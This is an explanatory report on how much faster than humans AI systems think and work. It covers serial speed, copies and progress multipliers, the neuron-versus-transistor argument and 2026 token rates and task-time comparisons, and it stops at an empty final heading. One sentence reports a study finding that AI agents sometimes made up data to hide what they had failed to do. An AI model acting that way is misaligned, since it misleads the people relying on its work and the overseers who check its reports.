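# How Much Faster Than Humans AI Systems Could Think, and What Software Speed-Ups Add

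## What it means for an AI to be faster than a person

The speed of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the rate at which it thinks or gets work done, usually compared with a person doing the same task. Speed matters a lot in forecasts of AI because AI systems have begun to do AI research. If they do it much faster than people, better systems should arrive sooner, but forecasters disagree widely about how much sooner.

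A common claim is that a machine thinks many times faster than a person, never stops, rewrites its own code, and so packs years of progress into one year. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI laboratories, predicts that most staff at the leading American labs will soon "neither sleep nor eat", and that their only objective will be to make themselves smarter. The claim about rewriting code has some basis in current practice. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but adds that no system can yet design its own successor unaided. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.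 However, *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers regard AI research tools as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the related term "singularity" in 1993. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished Good's explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a speed explosion, machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner, though each generation may be no cleverer than the last. Chalmers held that either explosion could in principle happen without the other, and he did not count a gain in speed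 alone as a gain in intelligence. He also noted that Solomonoff had discussed a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. In practice, speed and intelligence are not entirely separate, since a faster system can do more thinking before a deadline, which often leads to a better answer.

### One token at a time

Most of the systems this report covers are large language models, neural networks that learn from large collections of text. According to a Belfer Center glossary, they typically generate text by predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word on average. To produce one, the computer makes a forward pass, a single run of data through the network. The pass takes account of all the text so far and gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks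 either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and begins the next pass.

That last step is why the passes have to run one after another. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. The pass that produces the sum takes the 340 and the 68 as part of its input, so it cannot run until earlier passes have written them. Current models do much of their reasoning this way, writing long stretches of intermediate text before an answer, which takes many forward passes in sequence. By contrast, the tokens in a user's question all exist at the outset, so a chip can process them side by side. This is why a model can read a long document far faster than it could write one.

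If each pass takes ten milliseconds, the model writes 100 tokens a second, and a line of reasoning 10,000 tokens long (about 7,500 words) takes 100 seconds. Spreading the model over more chips can shorten each pass, though memory and communication limit how much. Running a second copy on a second set of chips produces another line of reasoning in the same 100 seconds, but doesn't speed up the first.

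### Four meanings of "faster"

Calling an AI system ten times faster than a person can mean any of four things. One is that it has greater serial speed, which is how fast one chain of thought advances when each step needs the result of the one before. The familiar comparison of neurons with transistors concerns only serial speed.

Thinking speed is separate from hours worked. If a person works eight hours a day and a machine thinks at the same pace for 24, the machine does three times as much work each day.

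A trained model is a file, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips can handle. Running more copies raises throughput, the total work that all copies do per second, but doesn't speed up any individual chain of thought.

The remaining meaning is less compute per unit of thought, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, an essay that compares imaginary AI companies, supposes an AI researcher that needs a fifth of a second on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for each second of human-level thought. One chip could then supply the thinking of five people. If the compute needed were halved, it could supply ten. Such a saving doesn't automatically make the AI faster, because the company can use it to run more copies, cut its bill or, up to a point, get quicker answers.

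Forecasts often give one number that mixes several of these. The same essay imagines an automated company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times faster than a human. A footnote explains that the 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, plus an allowance for better coordination and for passing easy tasks to weaker models. Without the factor of 3, about 17 remains, and only part of that is faster thought. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system for which a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The second 30 measures how fast tasks are finished. The system need not write or think at 30 times human speed, because a coder who makes fewer false starts also finishes sooner.

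The most important distinction for research is between the number of copies and their serial speed. For example, a job with ten steps, each taking an ordinary copy one day, could go to ten ordinary copies or to one copy that thinks ten times as fast.

| How the ten steps depend on each other | Ten ordinary copies | One copy, ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| No step needs another | 1 day | 1 day |
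| Five steps form a chain, five stand alone | 5 days | 1 day |
| Every step needs the one before | 10 days | 1 day |

Ten copies of an AI can check ten separate documents in the same time as one copy running ten times as fast. The fast copy finishes sooner on a ten-step proof in which each lemma rests on the previous one, because nine of the slow copies have to wait or repeat the same step. If each step takes a slow copy one day, the fast copy finishes the proof in the time the slow copies take to finish the first step. The fast copy can always match ten slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but the slow copies can't match it when each step depends on the last.

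Real research lies somewhere between the top and bottom rows, and economists often describe it with an exponent. In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, one participant uses 0.4, which he calls about the harshest penalty he has heard of and believes comes from studies of software engineering. With that exponent, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making the existing workers about 5 times faster (50 to the power 0.4). Using ten copies instead of one is equivalent to making the one copy about 2.5 times faster. Another participant explains why there might be a penalty: a thousand AI research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. An exponent of 0.4 would be too harsh if AI copies coordinate better than human teams, which they may, but nobody in the discussion offers a measurement.

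### From faster work to faster progress

Faster work on AI is not the same as faster progress in AI, and comparing them requires a unit of progress. The usual starting point is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. One simple measure the paper uses is the cost of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with three times the chips and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

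An effective year is the amount of AI progress that a calendar year brought before AI did much of the research. The progress multiplier is the number of effective years gained per calendar year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the example that, at a multiplier of 3, every year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a 9-fold gain in effective compute. At twice the rate, two such years fit into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

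The baseline also matters. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But AI was already helping with the research a year earlier, so this is not the same as a progress multiplier of 2.

Some authors also count only part of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without AI help would match one week with it, holding compute nearly constant, so their multiplier covers only software. In Anthropic's example, efficiency and compute each normally grow 3-fold a year, for a combined 9-fold. A software multiplier of 5 would raise efficiency growth to 3⁵, or 243-fold, while compute still grew 3-fold. The combined growth would be 729-fold, which is three years of normal progress, so a software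 multiplier of 5 corresponds to an overall multiplier of 3 in this example.

The labour speed-up is a different quantity again, the factor by which AI raises how much research work people and AI do in a given time, before counting other bottlenecks. It can be confused with a speed-up in progress itself. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in an April note that this could mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and clarified that it meant doubled progress, which is much harder to reach.

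Speeding up labour speeds up research by less, because experiments still take time to run. A research project with a ten-day cycle might need five days of thinking and coding, then five days to run an experiment on a fixed set of chips. A 10-fold labour speed-up cuts the thinking and coding to half a day, but the experiment still takes five days. The cycle now takes 5.5 days, so the project moves 1.8 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason in the same way about their superhuman coder. They suppose that it speeds up coding about 100-fold but put the gain in software progress at only about 5-fold, because waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would take up most of the remaining time. The ten-day example is too pessimistic in one respect. Labs run many projects at once, and researchers with time to spare can choose and design their experiments better, so the same chips may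 yield more.

There is a further loss, because software is only part of progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that the rest carries on at its old pace. On that footing

progress multiplier = 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1) × (1 − t)) + 3/5,

where L is the labour speed-up and t is the share of the gain that a shortage of compute for experiments takes away. The essay works out the case of a 3-fold labour speed-up, sets t at about a quarter, and arrives at 1.6. It also suggests the square root of L as a reasonable first guess at what survives the shortage. The same formula extends to a 10-fold speed-up.

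| Effect of limited compute for experiments | Multiplier at L = 3 | Multiplier at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Removes a quarter of the gain | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Removes half of the gain | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Leaves the square root of L | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Even with no shortage of compute, ten times the research labour gives fewer than five effective years per calendar year. The lower rows are probably more accurate at L = 10, because the essay suggests that each further bit of acceleration loses a larger share, as with tax brackets. These figures rest on one writer's rough guesses about the two fifths and about t, and a different split would change them considerably. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, even with abundant AI labour. They thought the overall pace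 might then be 2 to 20 times faster.

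## The argument from neurons and transistors

The argument that machines could think much faster than people is older than language models. It starts from the fact that transistors, the switches in a computer chip, are much faster than neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. If a chip could do the same thinking as a brain, it might do it in a tiny fraction of the time. This is a claim about serial speed and what physics allows, so it could be true even if no present system comes close.

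### Slow parts and fast parts

A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, and then needs a few milliseconds to recover. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* infers from these recovery times that neurons generally cannot fire more than 250 to 1,000 times a second. Average rates are much lower, probably around one spike a second. The signals also travel slowly. Ross (2011), in *Numbers*, gives 268 miles an hour, about 120 metres a second, for the fastest nerve signals in the human body, which run along motor neurons in the spinal cord. Some of the slowest, from the skin, travel at about one mile an hour. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals inside computers typically travel at about 200 million metres a second.

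Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, has drawn this contrast for more than twenty years. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described human thought as tuned to "massively parallel 200Hz biological neurons" (200Hz is 200 spikes a second). A reader replied in a mailing-list post, *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, that some neurons reach about 1,000 spikes a second. That would shrink the gap with transistors fivefold, which matters little when the gap is in the millions. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), he described a strong form of Good's intelligence explosion in which technological progress moves to the timescale of transistors.

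Yudkowsky (2008), in *True Sources of Disagreement*, put the possible speed-up at a million times, because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse (a connection between neurons) gives off about a million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for a one-bit operation. Given the last of these, Yudkowsky argued, better hardware could in principle use a millionth of the energy per operation, and so run a million times faster on the same power as the brain, about 20 watts. At the brain's own energy per operation, that speed would take 20 megawatts, far more than anything the size of a head could shed as heat.

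The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compared neurons, which peak at about 200 spikes a second, with a microprocessor running at 2 billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. He used "speed superintelligence" to mean a system that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, contrasts this with a collective of many minds and with a higher-quality mind that could do things people cannot do in practice.

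*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain. Such a mind would need only seconds to get through a book, and half a day to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day, which is roughly right, since eight hours times a million is about 900 years. Bostrom also imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a little too long, since a cup falls from a table in about 0.4 seconds, which would feel like just over an hour.

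### How many steps a thought takes

How fast a brain or computer thinks depends on how many steps a thought needs in sequence, as well as on how fast its parts are. Bostrom estimated that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous* gives the example of a sprinter, who can hear the starting gun, decide to run and begin moving in less than 150 milliseconds. At 200 spikes a second, there is time for about 30 spikes in a row.

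A short chain of steps helps the argument, because a fast machine would need to speed up only a few dozen steps to speed up the whole reaction. But a short chain also implies that the brain does an enormous amount of work at each step, with vast numbers of neurons active at once. A machine with too few circuits would have to do that work in sequence, and could lose much of its speed advantage.

The advantage of faster signals also depends on a system's size. Bostrom pointed out that if a signal must cross a system and return within ten milliseconds, a biological brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. A machine much bigger than a brain loses part of its speed advantage because its signals have farther to travel. A signal at 120 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in about 1.25 milliseconds, while a signal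 at 200 million metres a second crosses a 100-metre data hall in half a microsecond. The crossing is 2,500 times quicker in the machine, even though its signals travel more than a million times faster.

### The estimate of 10,000

Yudkowsky returned to the argument with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), this time making a large allowance for the complexity of neurons by assuming that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second. An unusually fast neuron fires about 100 times a second, so the machine would be 10,000 times faster.

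The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains what the 1,000 means. Hundreds of transistors might together represent the state of one neuron, and those transistors might have to change state 1,000 times in a row for each spike, because each change affects the next. The number counts only the operations that must happen in sequence. The total work behind a spike is far larger, since a typical neuron has about a thousand connections and a circuit that multiplies two numbers needs thousands of transistors. But those circuits can all work at once, so they make the machine bigger without lengthening the sequence. An ordinary processor takes around eight cycles to multiply two numbers, so 1,000 cycles leave room for more than a hundred multiplications in sequence.

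The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, an omission acknowledged in the supplement. According to the supplement, scientists have not agreed on how many transistors this computation would take, but a chain of well over 1,000 operations would be surprising. If it took another 1,000 operations, the multiple would fall to 5,000. Also comparing the machine with neurons that fire 1,000 times a second would reduce it to 500. So even if the estimate were 20 times too high, the machine would still be hundreds of times faster than a person.

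A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes there are enough circuits to give every neuron its own. The supplement describes the result as achievable with hardware that existed in 2025. The transistors did exist, but nobody has built a machine that arranges them this way.

### Clock cycles and tokens

The researcher Ege Erdil disputed the comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), where he argued that a chip's clock cycle is far too short to correspond to any useful step of computation. His example was the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,000 cycles. One that makes good use of the chip's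 arithmetic units takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

A large language model might have 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must run one after the other. With 200 multiplications of 100 microseconds each, a forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model generates 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. Dividing the chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate therefore compares a tiny fraction of one machine step with a whole step in the brain.

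Erdil's 20 milliseconds assumes that the operator wants high utilisation (the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program uses), so it is not a physical limit. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, enough for about 1,100 tokens a second. Only small multiplications are that quick, so a large model would have to split each of its multiplications across many chips, and communication between the chips would offset some of the time saved.

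His figures also allow a fairer comparison, between a step in the brain and a layer of a neural network. A layer resembles a brain step more than a clock cycle does, because in both the layer and the brain step many units combine their inputs at once and pass on the results. The table shows how much the choice of comparison changes the result.

| What the machine does | Rate for the machine | Rate for the person | Ratio |
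|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle, against one spike | 2 billion a second | 200 a second | 10 million |
| 1,000 transistor operations in a row, against one spike | 1 million a second | 100 a second | 10,000 |
| The quickest matrix multiplication on an A100, against one spike | 220,000 a second | 200 a second | 1,100 |
| A matrix multiplication with good utilisation, against one spike | 10,000 a second | 200 a second | 50 |
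| Writing at 50 tokens a second, against typing at 120 words a minute | 37 words a second | 2 words a second | 19 |

The two rows on matrix multiplication give a ratio between 50 and about 1,000. They are based on chips that people use, but they are only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether one matrix multiplication advances a train of thought as much as one round of spikes.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that specialised hardware could go much faster. The engineer calculated that if every connection in a model the size of GPT-3.5 had its own multiplication circuit, the machine would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100 and could run around a million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that a network with 10¹⁵ such circuits, laid out flat, would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs several microseconds to cross that area, which would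 limit a single shared clock to roughly 300,000 cycles a second, about 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer proposed splitting the design into thousands of optically linked chips, each with its own clock. That removes the limit on the clock, but as Erdil noted, signals still take time to travel between chips, and each token has to wait for them. A machine that size would therefore probably fall well short of a million times the brain's speed.

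### Does the brain's own computing power matter?

Erdil also compared how much computation brains and chips do. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, though the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. A forward pass of a leading model at the time took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so by his estimate the brain has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that total computation was a better measure than clock speed.

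Total computation measures throughput, however, and is a poor guide to how soon a single chain of thought will finish. One commenter objected that the 10¹⁵ figure describes activity inside the brain, and that a different process might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Erdil replied that what a computation costs today matters even if better software will make it cheaper later. That is a good reason to count operations when working out how many AI workers a company can afford, but it does not show that a thought needs as many operations as the brain uses.

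Human output gives some reason to doubt that it does. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. Its figure for speech is 13 bits a second, slightly more than the rate for typing at 120 words a minute. Slow movements don't fully explain these low rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. In one recent record, the study phase took about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, so the competitor took in roughly 12 bits a second with hardly any movement. A person may need some of the brain's other work, such as seeing and keeping balance, but a machine that only has to write proofs or code could do without much of it.

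Another reply was that models already write faster than people. A commenter estimated that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes 18,000 lines of code an hour, more than 100 times what a developer usually writes. Erdil objected that this ignores quality. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5 did, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task.

It makes more sense to compare how quickly AI systems and people do the same tasks. One commenter thought language models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people on such tasks. Another expected future AI systems to run a start-up at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human founder, except when they had to wait for others. Erdil said he would probably agree with a claim of that size if the AI had unlimited compute, but he thought the ratio of clock speed to firing rate was the wrong reason to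 believe it.

Even so, the first machine to match people at a task may be slower than they are. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when a program on a home computer could play like a top human only if it had far more time to think. Another commenter doubted that extra time was enough, because strong players also gained a lot from it and used it better than the programs did. Both accounts are evidence against the idea that a machine must be faster than people as soon as it is as skilled. An AI that could do original research only by searching through huge numbers of possibilities might at first be no faster than a human scientist.

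### Brain emulation and the price of speed

The argument is easiest to assess for a whole brain emulation, a program that would reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think as that person does. Nobody has built one, but it would take the same mental steps as the original, so its speed would be the number of simulated seconds that pass in each real second. A language model is harder to compare with a person because one human thought might correspond to a single token or to thousands. However, an emulation would also have to reproduce the brain's inefficient machinery, and would probably need more computation than the brain itself. The first emulations could well run slower than a living person.

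In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson argued that over a wide range the cost of running an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, because the brain does so much in parallel. Suppose that at human speed each processor simulates 1,000 neurons in turn. With twice as many processors, each simulates only 500, so the emulation runs twice as fast. The hardware costs twice as much per hour but finishes the job in half the time, so the job costs the same. This proportionality ends when there are no more neurons to divide among the processors, or when exchanging messages takes them longer than calculating. Beyond that point, which Hanson called the "top cheap speed", each further gain in speed costs more than the one before.

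An employer therefore pays no premium for getting a job done sooner, up to the top cheap speed. Hanson expected typical emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed, with a wide spread. One reason not to go much faster is the delay in talking to others. A message sent through optical fibre takes about 0.3 milliseconds to cross a 30-kilometre city and come back. That delay would feel like a third of a second, a normal pause in conversation, to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and like five minutes to one running at a million times.

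Power use also rises with speed. If an emulation needed only Erdil's 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 could run it at human speed on 700 watts. With perfect scaling, 1,000 times human speed would take 1,000 chips and 0.7 megawatts, and a million times would take a million chips and 700 megawatts. An H100 uses more than 200 million times as much energy per arithmetic operation as thermodynamics requires for erasing one bit. The comparison is a little unfair because each arithmetic operation involves many bits, but it shows that Yudkowsky's claim about heat applies to hardware far more efficient than today's.

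In 2008, Yudkowsky complained that the emulations in Hanson's economic models were cheaper and more numerous than people but "aren't even any faster". He thought this mattered because 10,000 researchers cannot do in one year what 100 researchers do in 100 years. Hanson's later account of costs strengthens that point. If 1,000 emulations at human speed cost the same as one at 1,000 times human speed, a buyer whose task is a long chain of dependent steps should choose the fast one.

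No known law of physics limits thought to the speed of neurons, and it looks physically possible for a machine with enough parallel hardware to think thousands of times faster than a human. How much faster an actual system would think depends on how many sequential steps it needs for a given piece of thinking and how long its hardware takes for each, so neither the 10,000 nor the million is a forecast for any system that someone is likely to build.

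## How fast current models think and work

In late 2026, the leading AI models write roughly 50 to 100 tokens a second in standard service, and several hundred in the fastest service on sale. Both rates are far faster than people speak or type. The models' speed advantage on whole tasks is harder to measure and often smaller. Models have often been slower than people in conversation and physical movement, where a prompt response matters more than a high rate of output.

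### Output speeds in 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is up to 14 times the standard speed, so the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second. The service uses Cerebras chips, and only a small group of customers initially had access. By October, OpenAI was also selling an Ultrafast mode for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which runs on Nvidia chips. According to Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, the gain from this mode is up to 8 times.

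Most of the standard speeds for other models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems independently. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's leading general model in November 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured more than 280 tokens a second on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model built for speed. The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

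| Model | Standard service (tokens a second) | Fastest service (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 | up to 750 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 | up to about 375 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | up to about 260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | about 130 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | over 280 | – |

In the last column, the speeds for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models are their measured standard speeds multiplied by the advertised speed-ups, so customers may often get lower speeds than listed.

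Newer models don't always generate text faster. GPT-6 Astra is slightly slower than GPT-5.6 Sol in standard service, while Anthropic made Fable 5.2 up to 30% faster than its predecessor, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, will get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Using fewer tokens shortens a task even if each token takes as long as before. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) supports OpenAI's claim, reporting that an OpenAI model needed the fewest tokens at almost any level of performance.

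The price of speed has fallen quickly. Willison reports in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* that Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026 that was 2.5 times as fast at six times the price, or $150 rather than $25 per million output tokens. Franzen reports that by November Fable 5.2 had a fast mode with the same speed gain at double the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast service still costs more, mainly because fewer customers can share each chip.

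Smaller models can go much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down coding model, passed 1,200 tokens a second in February 2026. That month the start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second with a chip built to run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Willison asked both Codex-Spark and the regular GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The regular model took much longer but drew a much better pelican.

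Willison also tried DiffusionGemma, a Google model that returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second. Ordinary models write one token at a time, but a diffusion model like this one starts with a passage of blanks and guesses many of them at once. It keeps some of the guesses, then runs again with those filled in. The runs still have to happen one after another, but ten might complete a passage that would take an ordinary model hundreds.

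Cerebras was already running Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, at about 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024, well above the 750 of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could not get several hundred tokens a second from a leading model until 2026.

### Tokens against human words

At 0.75 words a token, 750 tokens a second is about 34,000 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is about 225 times faster. At standard speed, it is 16 times faster than human speech. The ratios are very different for other human activities.

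| Human activity | Words a minute | Ratio at standard speed | Ratio at Ultrafast speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, ordinary typist | 50 | 48 | 675 |
| Speaking | 150 | 16 | 225 |
| Reading silently | 240 | 10 | 140 |
| Inner speech, a high estimate | 4,000 | 0.6 | 8 |

The row on reading compares a person's reading with a model's writing, so it understates how much faster models read.

Inner speech is the hardest of the four activities to time. Reciting a sentence silently takes nearly as long as saying it, but people often think in fragments that stand for whole sentences. Rodney Korba estimated in 1990 that inner speech, written out in full, would run at about 4,000 words a minute. If that is right, a model at standard speed thinks in words more slowly than a person does. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends heavily on how the fragments are expanded. But inner speech is the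 activity closest to what a reasoning model does when it writes out its intermediate steps, and it gives by far the lowest ratio of model speed to human speed.

Speed can also be compared in bits of information instead of words. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, puts human thought at 10 bits a second. According to ZME Science, that figure is based on a century of experiments, including reaction tests, typing, competitive video games and memory contests. The same article puts AI models at kilobits to megabits a second and calls this "millions of times faster than human cognition", but those rates are only 100 to 100,000 times the human figure.

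Measuring text in bits instead of words changes the comparison little. Zheng and Meister's figure of 13 bits a second for speech is about 5 bits a word. If a model's words carry as much information as a person's, 750 tokens a second is about 2,900 bits a second, again about 225 times the rate of speech.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the measure leaves out fast, unconscious control of the body, such as the constant corrections that keep a person upright on rough ground. Another problem is that it counts only a person's output, not the thinking behind it. A chess player who spends 20 minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or about 0.004 bits a second, which is almost useless for judging how fast the player was thinking.

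The ratio of 225 can be much too high, because a model may need many tokens to do what a person does in a single thought. Artificial Analysis' figures for Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting imply that it writes about 270,000 tokens on an average test task, or about 200,000 words, the length of two novels. A person would need far fewer to do the same task. For example, a person may see at a glance that a chart's axis has the wrong label, while a model might use thousands of tokens to work that out.

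It can also be too low. In one minute at standard speed, a model writes about 2,400 words, which an ordinary typist would need 48 minutes just to type. If the text is a working program or a careful summary of a contract, the thinking could take a person the rest of the day.

### How long whole tasks take

A better measure is how long a model takes to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* estimates this by dividing the tokens a model writes per task by its token rate. The tasks come from nine tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, which also produce an overall score. Customers can choose a model's effort level, and this choice affects the time per task far more than the token rate does.

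| Model and effort setting | Score | Tokens a second | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 52 | 46 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 55 | 48 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 55 | 47 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | 45 | 19.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | 103 | 44.1 |

GPT-6 Astra takes six times as long per task at maximum effort as at low effort, though it writes at almost the same rate. Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra but takes more than twice as long. It writes tokens more than twice as fast, but it writes about five times as many. The quickest models include GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that takes 0.6 minutes per task at low effort, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at low effort.

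A model can therefore become faster at a task without writing any faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated results on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer through its screen. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Since GPT-6 Astra's standard token rate is no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, it probably saved most of the time by taking fewer steps or writing less at each one.

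None of these figures includes a person doing the same work. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was an early attempt to time both. It gave human experts and AI agents seven problems in AI research engineering, such as making a kernel run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents were quick to try things but gained less from extra time. Their speed advantage therefore depended on how good a result was needed, and they had none for the best results, which they never reached. Those agents ran on 2024 models, and the time people need to overtake agents has probably grown a lot since.

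OpenAI's 2025 study GDPval extended the comparison to ordinary professional work. It used assignments from 44 occupations that took experienced professionals about seven hours on average. OpenAI found that leading models finished them roughly 100 times faster, which would be about four minutes each. This figure counts only the time the models spent generating, not the time a person would need to check and correct the result. Graders rated the best model's work as equal to or better than the professional's in just under half of cases.

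*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, by Zora Wang and colleagues, found a smaller gap. AI agents took 88% less time than human workers on the same tasks, making them eight to nine times faster. But the agents' work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide what they had failed to do. A speed ratio is only fair at equal quality, so both ratios overstate the advantage of 2025 models. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a comparison at equal quality should now be more favourable to them.

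METR's better-known measure is the time horizon. A time horizon of eight hours means that a model can complete, with a stated reliability, tasks that take skilled people eight hours. The model itself may take twenty minutes or two days, so the time horizon doesn't measure its speed, though it is easy to misread that way.

### Writing and waiting

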